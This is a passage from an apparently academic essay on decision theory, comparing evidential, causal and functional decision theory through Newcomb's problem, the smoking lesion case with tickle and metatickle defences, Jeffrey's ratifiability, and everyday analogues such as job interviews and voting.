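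Wolpert and Benford miss this structure because they work with only two variables, and a common cause would be a third variable. In their 2018 version, they worry that some hybrid of the two games might fit the story better, but the hybrid they examine merges the same two diagrams. They could answer that a player who is really free can choose with the same probabilities whatever her brain state, which would destroy the correlation. But none of the 1,000 players does that. Their brain states influence how they decide, and CDT requires only that the decision have no effect on the box.

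Probability alone also doesn't determine what CDT recommends, because P(*y*, *g*) could be identical whether or not your choice affects the prediction. Wolpert and Benford claim that the paradox and its solution stay the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after you choose. For a causal decision theorist, that depends on what the algorithm uses. If it runs tonight on data from last week, your choice this afternoon can't affect the result, and you should take both boxes. If it looks at what you chose, your choice causes the box to be full or empty, and you should take one.

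Philosophers who assume a common cause still disagree about the case for taking both boxes. Simon Burgess, in work discussed below, assumes a common cause and concludes that a player in front of the boxes should take both. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, make the same assumption but reject the standard argument for taking both. They compare decisions to golf swings, which take time, and argue that a decision has to cohere with the player's other psychological states. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues that the usual reasoning on both sides is incomplete until we consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that considering this supports a form of CDT.

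Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* gives a different reason for asking how the predictor works. Timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, extends the diagrams that causal decision theorists use to show computations whose results are correlated, including the player herself. As under FDT, she takes one box if the predictor ran or modelled her reasoning. If the prediction and her choice instead share a cause that has nothing to do with her reasoning, such as some other trait, the theory gives the same answer as CDT. A brain scan known only to correlate with people's choices could fit either case.

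### Before and after the scan

The usual wording is also imprecise about timing. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess distinguishes between the time before the predictor has gathered the information it will use and the time after. Burgess argues that before this point you can still influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box, so you should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards you can't influence it, so you should take both boxes.

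Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. A causal decision theorist has no reason to object, because a commitment that shows up in the scan helps cause the million to be put in the box.

Burgess's advice for the later period rests on a distinction between evidence you have and evidence you would have. The high probability of the million given one-boxing depends on evidence that you will get only if you one-box, so it is hypothetical while you are still deciding. On the evidence you have, the million is as likely to be there whichever option you are considering, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. This clearly explains why two-boxers are unmoved by the predictor's record, but a follower of EDT will not accept it as an objection, because she recommends treating an act as evidence before performing it.

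The division separates some arguments that people run together. A one-boxer who says that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box is right about anyone the predictor has not yet examined, but that alone doesn't give someone already standing in front of the boxes a reason to take only one. Gardner's readers sensibly asked when the being made its prediction, although the important moment is when it collected its information, not when it predicted your choice.

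Committing yourself may be difficult. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a fortune if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow, which would make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you drink it. You therefore have a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it. If you foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention.

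A two-boxer awaiting the scan is in much the same position. She wants to intend to take one box, but expects to find two-boxing irresistible when the time comes. She could sign a contract to pay $2,000 if she touches the visible box. Taking both would then leave her $1,000 worse off than taking one, and CDT would recommend one box even after the scan. But the contract changes the payoffs, so she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem.

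### A description that refers to itself

Burgess also hoped to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against philosophers who think it is fundamentally defective. These include Maitzen and Wilson, who argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003) that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem because a description of it would have to be infinitely long.

Maitzen and Wilson begin with a player who faces the boxes without believing that anyone's prediction affects what is in them. She should obviously take both, since she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. To turn this into Newcomb's problem, we have to add that she believes the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. Maitzen and Wilson then ask in which circumstances she would be taking them. Circumstances in which she lacks the belief would be the wrong ones, so they must be circumstances in which she believes the predictor has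 predicted how many boxes she will take. But that answer also ends with "how many boxes she will take", so they can ask the same question about it, and so on without end.

Maitzen and Wilson think the problem's description can end only if two-boxing is trivially the right answer. In that case, "how many boxes you will take" could simply mean "two". The player would believe that the predictor expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. Taking only that box would be absurd, and nobody would have found the problem interesting. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that either the problem is trivial or its description never ends. Their argument does not depend on the predictor's reliability or method, or on the amount of money in the boxes. If it succeeds, stating the predictor's accuracy and the causal structure will not complete the description.

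But the prediction is about one particular act, and we can identify an act by its time and place without listing what anyone believes when it happens. Suppose that last Tuesday the predictor wrote "one" or "two" on a card to forecast how many boxes you would take from this table at noon today. That description is finite, and you understand it. You will take the boxes in whatever circumstances hold at noon. Those will include your belief about the card, but we don't have to mention that belief to say which act the card is about. The words "how many" don't have to mean "two" either, just as you can believe that your dentist has noted how many fillings you need without knowing what number she wrote.

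Maitzen and Wilson raise and answer three objections to their argument. One is that the story doesn't need a predictor, as long as the player thinks the million is likely if she takes one box and unlikely if she takes both. They reply that without a predictor it is hard to see why anyone would believe this while also believing that her choice doesn't affect what is in the box. They also say that the regress comes back. By the textbook definition, the probability of the million given one-boxing exists only if the player gives one-boxing a probability above zero. They argue that a rational player won't do so unless she already accepts that one-boxers probably find the million, and she can't accept that unless the conditional probability exists.

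These two requirements depend on each other, but a player can meet both at once. If she is undecided, she may assign a probability of 0.5 to one-boxing and 0.99 to the million being in the box given that she one-boxes, without settling either number first. Or she can treat the conditional probability as basic, as Spohn suggested.

Maitzen and Wilson credit an anonymous referee with another objection, that all of game theory is circular in this way. Player A is rational if A chooses the best strategy assuming that B is rational, and likewise for B. They reply that this would be a useless definition, since nobody could understand it without already knowing what "rational" means. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but conditions can depend on each other without defining anything. For example, anyone who keeps substituting the equations *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2 into each other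 will never finish, yet the equations are intelligible, and *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 satisfy both.

The last objection is that people seem to understand the idea of a God who foreknows what they will do, although God must then foreknow what they will do given their belief in that foreknowledge, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they do not claim to understand omniscient foreknowledge, and that some philosophers think omniscience is incoherent. A party invitation would make a better comparison. The hosts write, "We have guessed whether you will accept this invitation, and have ordered the food accordingly." The guest understands them, and the hosts don't need an infinite intellect to make the guess.

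Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Maitzen and Wilson say that when the game is played only once, a rational player cooperates only if she believes that the other will cooperate, so her payoff depends on whether the other believes that she believes that the other will cooperate, and so on without end. But a necessary condition for an event need not be part of what we mean when we say that the event happened. For example, you were born only if your mother was, and she was born only if hers was, but you can understand the statement that you were born without tracing your ancestors.

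In a footnote, Maitzen and Wilson come close to conceding the point. Game theorists often assume that the players have common knowledge of the rules, which means that each knows the rules, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows *that*, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson say it is unclear to them that this regress makes every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. They are right to hesitate, because if an umpire reads out the rules while the players watch each other listening, the players can work out as many levels of the series as they like from that one scene, and they understand the scene without doing so.

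According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can count against a theory either because it is objectionable in itself or because it reveals some other flaw. Maitzen and Wilson need the regress to be objectionable in itself, which it would be if a player had to complete it before she could understand what anyone had predicted. She can expand "what I will do here" as often as she likes, but she doesn't have to, because she already understands the words.

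Self-reference can also cause problems in other cases. Maitzen and Wilson, like Slezak, compare Newcomb's problem with the Liar sentence, but Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) offers a more useful test. In his account, a choice is paradoxical when taking any available option would imply that the chooser had violated the norm guiding her choice. In his 1983 example, Adam is about to play checkers for $100, and his opponent promises him $1,000 if he behaves irrationally. Losing on purpose looks irrational, but if it would win him the bonus, it is rational and so doesn't qualify for the bonus.

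The player's description of her situation in Newcomb's problem refers to her own choice, but neither choice undermines the reason for it in this way. A two-boxer who finds only $1,000 has still followed the dominance principle, and a one-boxer who finds an empty box has still chosen the option with the higher conditional expected utility.

### Facts that change the answer

The usual wording is therefore intelligible but incomplete, and which omissions matter depends on the theory.

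| Fact left out | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the predictor is right about one-boxers, and about two-boxers | Can reverse the answer | No effect | Matters if the accuracy comes from modelling her reasoning |
| Whether her choice influences the contents of the box | No effect once she has those figures | Can reverse the answer | Can reverse the answer if nobody modelled her reasoning |
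| Whether the predictor modelled her reasoning or read an unrelated trait | No effect once she has those figures | No effect | Can reverse the answer |
| Whether the predictor has already gathered its information | No effect once she has those figures | Decides whether she should first try to commit herself to one box | No effect on the choice of one box, if the predictor models her reasoning |

The figures in the top row have to be the player's own, given everything she knows, so they may change if she knows something about herself that other players don't. Most readers can already answer the causal question from Nozick's wording, because his being acts before you choose and cannot revise what it did. A follower of EDT has the strongest objection, because if she is told only that the predictor is highly reliable, she can't tell whether one-boxing is worth $950,000 or $190.

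A writer can repair the case by specifying that the predictor studied how you reason before you had heard of the game, that it has predicted correctly for 99 percent of the people who took one box and 99 percent of those who took both, and that nothing you do now affects what is in the box. With those additions, EDT and FDT recommend taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both.

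## The smoking lesion and what the agent knows about itself

The statistics in a Newcomb-like case describe other people, and the agent usually knows things about herself that they leave out. Decision theorists have argued about this mainly through a medical case called the smoking lesion. Smoking is harmless in this case, and smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a tendency to smoke. The agent enjoys smoking and knows all this, but she has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

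Nozick's man choosing between baseball and an academic career faces the same kind of choice. Brian Skyrms published the smoking version in 1980. Jeffrey recalls in *Decision* that the statistician R. A. Fisher took its premise seriously, urging scientists in 1959 to consider whether a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

### Why the case counted against EDT

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the case, 99 percent of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had noticed that Newcomb's problem becomes this one if you change the labels. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, refraining corresponds to taking one box, and the cancer corresponds to the empty box. A follower of EDT refrains because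 smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes because smoking has no effect on the lesion.

Almost everyone thinks the agent in the smoking lesion case should smoke. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees. He imagines a healthy non-smoker asking a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and that refraining would only have deprived her of a pleasure. Two-boxers give the same answer when one-boxers ask why they aren't rich. They argue that anyone who accepts this answer from the smoker should accept it from them.

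Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is not parallel to Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor examined her, because it would make the million more likely. She would refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, even if it were offered before any cancer developed, because it wouldn't make cancer any less likely. This is a real difference between the cases, although a two-boxer can say that it concerns what to do before the prediction, not after it.

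A supporter of EDT could accept that she should refrain. Most have preferred to deny that EDT gives that advice.

### A craving she can feel

The lesion must influence smoking somehow, most obviously by making people want to smoke. Someone who notices this desire, or "tickle", already has evidence that she has the lesion before she decides. According to the tickle defence, smoking then gives her no further evidence of it, so EDT recommends that she smoke.

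Suppose half of 1,000 people have the lesion. A craving affects 90 percent of those with the lesion and 10 percent of those without it. Eighty percent of the people with the craving smoke, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

| | With the lesion | Without it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smokers | 365 | 85 | 81% |
| All non-smokers | 135 | 415 | 25% |
| Smokers with a craving | 360 | 40 | 90% |
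| Non-smokers with a craving | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Smokers without a craving | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Non-smokers without a craving | 45 | 405 | 10% |

Someone who looks only at the top two rows will think smoking is very bad news. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs and cancer rates, smoking is worth about $196,000 to her and refraining about $749,000. But if she knows she has the craving, her probability of having the lesion is 90 percent whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT and CDT agree that she should smoke.

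The arithmetic works only if the lesion influences smoking entirely, or almost entirely, through the craving. Survival is worth so much more than smoking that EDT recommends refraining if smoking raises a craver's probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that 81 percent of cravers with the lesion smoke, compared with 80 percent of cravers without it. The probability of having the lesion is then 90.1 percent for a craver who smokes and 89.5 percent for one who doesn't, which makes refraining worth about $4,700 more than smoking.

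Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever, because most people judge that the agent should smoke without considering what her craving reveals, and so are probably reasoning about causes. They may well be, but a supporter of EDT only needs to show that EDT gives the same verdict. A more serious limit on the defence is Ahmed's remark, which Neal quotes with approval, that if you can feel the tickle, you are not in a case we could use to tell which theory is correct.

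### Beliefs, desires and decision rules

Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases without a noticeable craving. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes his central assumption: if a common cause leads a rational person to an act, it does so by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best. So once she knows what she believes and wants, which philosophers call a metatickle, her act provides no further evidence about the common cause.

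Eells applied this to Newcomb's problem too. He could think of only one explanation for the predictor's success, which was that the prediction and the player's choice have a common cause. If that cause influences her choice only through beliefs and desires that she knows she has, she should think the million equally likely whichever option she takes, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Slezak objects that the only relevant brain state is the one in which she decides, which comes too late to influence the prediction. But an earlier state can cause that one, and the predictor can examine the earlier state. Slezak also objects, more fairly, that the story never mentions a common cause.

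The lesion might also influence how a person chooses without changing what she believes or wants, for instance by inclining her to follow CDT. Ahmed thinks this absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking should do so just as much in people who have never heard of the lesion, and for them EDT and CDT recommend the same thing. Eells instead dismissed the idea on the grounds that a rational person uses the right decision rule whether or not she has a lesion.

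Neal answers both by changing the story so that everyone knows about the lesion, everyone wants to smoke, and interviewers find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The only remaining explanation for the correlation is that people with the lesion tend to use a rule that recommends smoking. Neal replies to Eells that decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show that many careful people are wrong about decision theory, whichever side is right. This seems correct. A person can try hard to be rational and still choose by a mistaken rule, and a gene or an injury could make the mistake more likely.

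Even so, Neal's version depends on people not knowing their own rule. Suppose a woman knows that she follows EDT. She then already knows that she belongs to the group in which the lesion is rare, and smoking would not change that. EDT therefore recommends smoking, just as CDT does. But if followers of both theories smoke, a lesion that inclines people towards one theory no longer correlates with smoking. The correlation lasts only if people discover which rule they use by seeing what they choose. That is plausible for people who have never studied decision theory, but much less so for the ideal agents in a textbook.

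Neal thinks you should smoke even if your choice is the only evidence of which decision rule you follow. He compares this case to noticing that people who, in your opinion, choose rationally get cancer more often than people who choose badly. Few of us would try to avoid cancer by making a decision we thought was irrational.

### Jeffrey's two responses

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats the metatickle argument as a defence of EDT in its original form, and contrasts it with Jeffrey's conservative revision of the theory. In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it would still look best to you once you had decided on it.

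The test separates deciding from acting. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 percent of people who decide to take one box and 99 percent of those who decide to take both, and that her prediction is unrelated to whether people carry out their decisions.

| You have decided on | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking both | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
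| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

Someone who has decided on one box already has evidence that it contains the million, and would gain $1,000 by switching to both boxes at the last moment. Only two-boxing therefore passes Jeffrey's ratifiability test, and by the same reasoning only smoking passes in the lesion case. But this assumes that the predictor foresees the decision and not any slip in carrying it out. If the predictor foresees the act itself, slips included, then someone who has decided on one box should expect the opaque box to be empty if she takes both by mistake. One-boxing then passes the test and two-boxing fails it. Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability breaks down in some cases.

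He went on to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions at all, and in *Decision* he uses Fisher's gene to explain why. Suppose 30 percent of people have the bad version of the gene. Of these, 90 percent smoke and 20 percent get cancer. Of people with the good version, 50 percent smoke and 1 percent get cancer. A smoker who knows nothing about her genes has a 9.3 percent chance of cancer if she continues and a 2.5 percent chance if she quits, so quitting looks better to a follower of EDT. If she then learned which version she had, her chance would be the same whether she continued or quit, 20 percent with the bad version and 1 percent with the good, so continuing would be better in both cases.

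Jeffrey uses these figures to contrast Fisher's case with an ordinary decision, in which the chance of an outcome given an act stays the same while you make up your mind. That stability lets you use the chance to judge what the act would achieve. In Fisher's case, the chance of cancer given smoking shifts as the smoker learns about her gene, and only the chances given the gene stay the same. Jeffrey concludes that she is ignorant of which gene is moving her more than she is undecided. Depending on the gene, she is committed to either nine-to-one or even odds of smoking, and definitely quitting is not an option. Like Rabinowicz, he notes that the conditional probabilities in a Newcomb problem can fix the player's odds on her own act.

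Jeffrey's point about which chances stay fixed explains well why the raw statistics mislead. His claim that the agent has nothing to decide is harder to accept. If 90 percent of people with the bad gene smoke, it doesn't follow that each of them has a fixed 90 percent chance of smoking. The figure may record how their deliberations turned out. Jeffrey's description suits people who repeatedly resolve to quit and then relapse, but not a player in front of two boxes, who, as he says himself, can easily take one or both.

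### Learning about yourself by deliberating

Eells and Jeffrey say little about how a person acquires the self-knowledge their arguments rely on. Huttegger looks for an explanation in Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which a player repeatedly shifts her probabilities towards whichever option currently looks better.

Suppose that an undecided player thinks the million is 99 percent likely if she takes one box and 1 percent likely if she takes both. Skyrms assumed that the gap between these figures shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, because by then her act gives her no new evidence. If she starts out equally inclined to take one box or both, the gap is wide and she moves towards one box. As she nears certainty, the gap falls below 0.1 percentage points, so two-boxing looks better and she moves back a little. She settles where the two options are worth the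 same.

Suppose her probability of taking both boxes is *x* and the gap is 0.98 × 4*x*(1 − *x*). The gap equals 0.001 when *x* is about 0.00026, so she ends up 99.97 percent likely to take one box. The metatickle was supposed to lead her to take both, but in this model it does so only if she was almost certain to take both from the start.

Huttegger drops the assumption that a player learns about herself only by becoming sure of her act. She can work out what her beliefs and desires reveal about the prediction while she is still undecided. If her act then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, two-boxing looks $1,000 better however likely she thinks each prediction is, and she moves towards it. EDT and CDT then agree about Newcomb's problem. Huttegger thinks they can still conflict when an agent doesn't expect her decision to fully control what she does, as might happen with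 a smoker who suspects that habit will overrule her conclusion.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends the model to unstable problems, such as one in which a man must choose a city knowing that Death has probably predicted his choice. On one plausible account of what the man learns about himself, his deliberation never settles on an answer. Even in stable cases, Huttegger's result shows only what EDT recommends to someone whose reflection uncovers everything her act could reveal. It does not establish whether anyone's reflection does so.

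### Whose statistics are they?

Suppose introspection fails and a follower of EDT has only the statistics as evidence. She may still learn very little from them, because most of the people they describe don't follow EDT.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example follow EDT, that the lesion doesn't affect who does, and that all 20 refrain because they regard smoking as bad news. About ten of them have the lesion. A member of this group who refrains therefore has a 50 percent chance of having the lesion, and the 25 percent she hoped for applies to other people. EDT also requires her to compare this with her chance of having the lesion if she smokes, but she has no data for that figure because nobody in her group has ever smoked.

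The agent could imagine that she smokes because of a slip. If slips are unrelated to the lesion, smoking is no evidence of it, and according to EDT she should smoke. If the lesion causes the slips, smoking is evidence that she has it, but then she didn't choose to smoke, and the case is no longer about what she should choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the probabilities EDT uses in this case are inaccurate for the agent. To make them accurate, the case would have to place her among people who choose by some other procedure, without her knowing this or her own desires. They consider that setup so contrived and unfair to EDT that they advise philosophers to abandon the case, even though their own theory gives the popular answer.

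A story in which everyone reliably follows EDT and EDT recommends refraining contradicts itself, because nobody smokes and so smoking can't be correlated with anything. If the story doesn't specify how the others choose, it is merely incomplete.

Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, agrees that the usual case is ill-posed and tries to build a sound one. In this version, a factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own values to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs can't access those values or watch the calculation, so the robot can learn whether it likes smoking only from what it does.

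All the robots follow EDT, except that they very occasionally act at random. If they all refrained apart from those random acts, smoking would be no evidence of anything, and the smoke-lovers would start. But if every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be near-certain proof that the hunter was coming, and they would stop. They settle in between, smoking slightly more often than they would through random acts alone. A reader who worked through the equations under Demski's post found that, with equal numbers of each kind, a smoke-lover smokes one and a half times as often as another robot. Smoking then goes with a 60 percent chance of destruction and refraining with about 50 percent, so the two are equally good (10 − 60 = −50).

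So these smoke-lovers nearly always refrain, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Smoke-lovers that followed CDT would smoke and be better off by 10. The statistics in this case come from a population that follows EDT, so nobody can object that they describe the wrong agents.

This requires the robots not to know their own values, which is a serious drawback, and Demski concedes that it is bad design. Another reader used the same ignorance against CDT. Suppose a smoke-lover doesn't mind being destroyed, and smoking gives it 10 but later sickness takes away 100 if it survives. Since the hunter will destroy it, it should smoke. A robot that follows CDT thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being a smoke-lover, values smoking at −40, and refrains. A robot that follows EDT infers from its own act that it is a smoke-lover, values smoking at 10, and smokes. A third reader defended CDT's choice as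 the right one given what the robot knows. But the same defense could be made for Demski's EDT robots, so the case against EDT is weaker than it first looks, and agents who can't see what drives their choices may do badly under either theory.

A case that doesn't depend on self-ignorance would be a better test. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. Once the agent receives it, paying means that there is no scandal and refusing means that there is one, so EDT recommends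 paying, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

Even if the agent knows its desires perfectly and knows which theory it follows, EDT still recommends paying. The correlation comes from the researcher's rule, so it is clear whose behaviour it describes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also look for a better counterexample. They think David Lewis was right that EDT rewards burying one's head in the sand, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because theories such as FDT agree with EDT there.

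### An agent certain of its theory

FDT recommends smoking because the lesion neither runs nor models the agent's decision procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, the lesion determines whether she likes smoking, and she can't tell whether she likes it. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. Her current reasoning, which counts smoking as a pleasure, controls what she does only if she has the lesion. Otherwise, reasoning based on other preferences controls it. Smoking therefore comes out better than refraining by *p* × $1,000.

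This agent doesn't know what she likes, yet she is certain that she follows FDT. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason for assuming this certainty or for holding it fixed in every hypothetical. Under this assumption, if FDT in fact recommends smoking, she can consider refraining only by supposing something mathematically impossible, because FDT is a mathematical function. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refrains, which might easily have been true.

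He is right that the assumption needs an argument, especially since the debate has long questioned what other agents know about themselves. But the verdicts in these two cases don't seem to depend on it. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks there is only a probability *c* that FDT controls her choice. Imagining a different output from FDT changes her act and the prediction only if FDT does control her choice, so one-boxing comes out ahead by *c* × $979,000, which is positive for any *c* above zero. Schwarz's replacement also has a difficulty in the lesion case. If the lesion makes people the kind who smoke, we need a rule for whether supposing that an agent is that kind of person also means supposing that she has the lesion.

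### What the lesion case needs, and whether Newcomb's problem needs it too

For the smoking lesion to test EDT, the storyteller must stipulate that smoking is still evidence of the lesion among people who know everything the agent knows about her desires, her reasoning and her decision theory. The storyteller must also explain how the lesion can influence her choice without her noticing, while her theory still determines what she chooses. The usual version does neither, so it doesn't refute EDT. Demski's robots meet both requirements, but they show only that EDT can go wrong for agents who lack access to their own motives.

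Newcomb's problem can have the same gap, even when the storyteller gives the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice. Suppose 500 players follow EDT and take one box, and 500 follow CDT and take both. The predictor relies only on a questionnaire that identifies a player's theory 99 percent of the time. As in the brain-scan story, 495 of the one-boxers and five of the two-boxers get the million. But a player who knows that she follows EDT should think the million is 99 percent likely to be there whatever she does, because the questionnaire detected her theory and not her choice. Taking both boxes is worth $991,000 to her and taking one is worth $990,000, so EDT recommends taking both. If the EDT players follow that recommendation, the accuracy figures for each choice are no longer true.

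Neal closes the gap by stipulating that nothing a player knows, including how her deliberation is going, changes her probability that the prediction is right given her choice. Eells would say that a fully reflective player can't meet this condition. He may be right if the predictor reads only her beliefs, her desires or her theory. But if the predictor follows her reasoning to its conclusion, including her self-knowledge, she can know a great deal about herself before she reaches that conclusion and still learn something about the box from her decision. The same repair isn't available for the smoking case, because a lesion doesn't follow anyone's reasoning.

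## Predictors who are right six times in ten

Newcomb's problem does not need a predictor who can follow a stranger's reasoning to its conclusion, which few people could do. Gallow describes an evil genius who has scanned the brains of thousands of players and whose predictions are correct for 60 percent of them, whichever option they take. With the usual boxes, a follower of EDT values taking one box at 0.6 × $1,000,000, or $600,000, and taking both at $1,000 plus 0.4 × $1,000,000, or $401,000. A follower of CDT still takes both. A shrewd friend might well guess right six times in ten, so a critic can't dismiss this version by saying that nobody could predict so well.

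When the predictor is this weak, EDT and CDT recommend different choices only if the visible prize is small compared with the hidden one. At 60 percent accuracy, EDT ranks the two options equally if the visible prize is $200,000, a fifth of the hidden prize. If the visible prize is $300,000, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

### People who read one another

Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, thinks most decisions people face in dealing with one another are Newcomb-like. We form impressions of strangers almost at once, sometimes from a photograph, and we pick up on expressions they can't control. If those impressions are even slightly correlated with what someone will do, and we treat her accordingly, she faces something like Newcomb's problem.

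Soares's example is a job interview. The interviewer will hire a candidate who looks confident when she walks in, and the job is worth $100,000 to her. If she looks shy, she won't get it, and if she then acts boldly, the interviewer will laugh at her, which she would pay $10 to avoid. Whichever way she looks, acting timidly is never worse for her and may be $10 better. But candidates who are going to act timidly tend to look shy beforehand. Soares makes this link perfect, but EDT would favour acting boldly even if the link were much weaker. If a candidate's look matches her later behaviour 60 percent of the time, EDT values acting boldly at $59,996 and acting timidly at $40,000.

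Even if people are readable, FDT recommends boldness in an interview only if the interviewer is picking up on how the candidate will reason once she sits down. A candidate with a naturally quiet voice may look shy however boldly she is about to behave, and then the case resembles the smoking lesion. Many everyday acts also have consequences that give CDT a reason to recommend them. People who break promises get a reputation for it, and a follower of CDT who has an interview next week would practise being bold. Soares accepts that such a person would commit herself in advance, and that reputation and a sense of honour already protect most people from doing badly in such cases.

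Another difference is that by the time we act, we usually know how other people have treated us. Suppose a landlord chose a tenant because she looked reliable, and she is now leaving the country and wondering whether to clean the flat as she promised. She has lived there for a year, so she knows that the landlord trusted her. Her choice may be evidence of how she looked to him, but it gives her no new evidence about whether he let her the flat. She is like someone in Newcomb's problem who has already seen inside the opaque box. The interview avoids this difficulty because the candidate has to act before she learns what the interviewer thinks of her.

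### A vote as evidence about other voters

Ahmed is stricter than Soares about which everyday cases qualify. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz's commentary on a chapter of Ahmed's book, Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic. David Lewis showed in 1979 that two prisoners can face the same payoffs as a player in Newcomb's problem. Each gets $1,000 for betraying the other, and $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. If they think alike, each one's silence is evidence of the other's, and EDT recommends silence even if their choices match only slightly more than half the time.

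A large election resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with millions of players, and Ahmed suggests that a voter can treat her own turnout as evidence about people like her. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* develops the example with a voter in a safe state, which her preferred candidate has well over a 99 percent chance of winning. Her vote will almost certainly change nothing, and voting will take her a couple of hours. But whatever leads her to vote is probably also leading similar people to vote in states where the result is in doubt.

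To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose her candidate wins if 62 percent of people like her turn out and loses if only 60 percent do, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she votes, the probability of the higher turnout is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.60), or 50.8 percent. If she stays home, it is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.40), or 48.7 percent. So the chance of victory is about 2.1 percentage points higher given that she votes. If voting costs her the equivalent of $50, EDT recommends voting if she values the victory at more than about $2,400.

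Under CDT, a voter considers only the chance that her own vote decides the election. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an optimistic estimate of one in ten million for a voter in a swing state. At those odds, spending $50 to vote is worthwhile only if she values the victory at $500 million or more, which is possible if she counts the benefits to everybody else.

People do seem to treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Psychologists have found that people who behave in a certain way think that behavior is more common than other people do, and that people estimate its frequency more accurately when first asked what they would do themselves. Bermúdez doubts that this shows how voters reason, since someone who plans to vote Yes and expects many others to do the same may just like being on the winning side. He also points out that loyalty and a sense of duty affect how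 people value voting, so we can't assume that a voter would rather stay at home if her vote made no difference.

The more serious difficulty is that an informed voter has other evidence. If she knows from a reliable survey that 62 percent of people like her have already voted, her own vote adds no further evidence, and the 2.1 points disappear. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* makes a similar point about election day, when a voter has already seen how many people like her behaved. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that polls leave the swing states uncertain, and that a poll may even show a voter how closely others resemble her. Both points are correct, but her vote still has to give her evidence about other people's turnout that she couldn't already infer from the polls and from how keen she feels to vote. It also has to be stronger evidence about her own side than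 about her opponents, who may be turning out because of the same issue.

### A predictor who knows your home town

Bermúdez thinks this difficulty arises in every realistic case because, as Gallow explains, a player can get all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. His argument extends the tickle defence from a craving to whatever the predictor relied on. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that no ideal agent could face a Newcomb problem, while every other contributor to the collection argues or assumes that such problems are possible.

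Suppose a predictor knows only which of two towns each player comes from. Most people in Easton take one box and most people in Weston take both, so he fills the opaque box only for players from Easton.

| Home town | Took one box | Took both boxes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 600 | 400 | Full |
| Weston | 400 | 600 | Empty |

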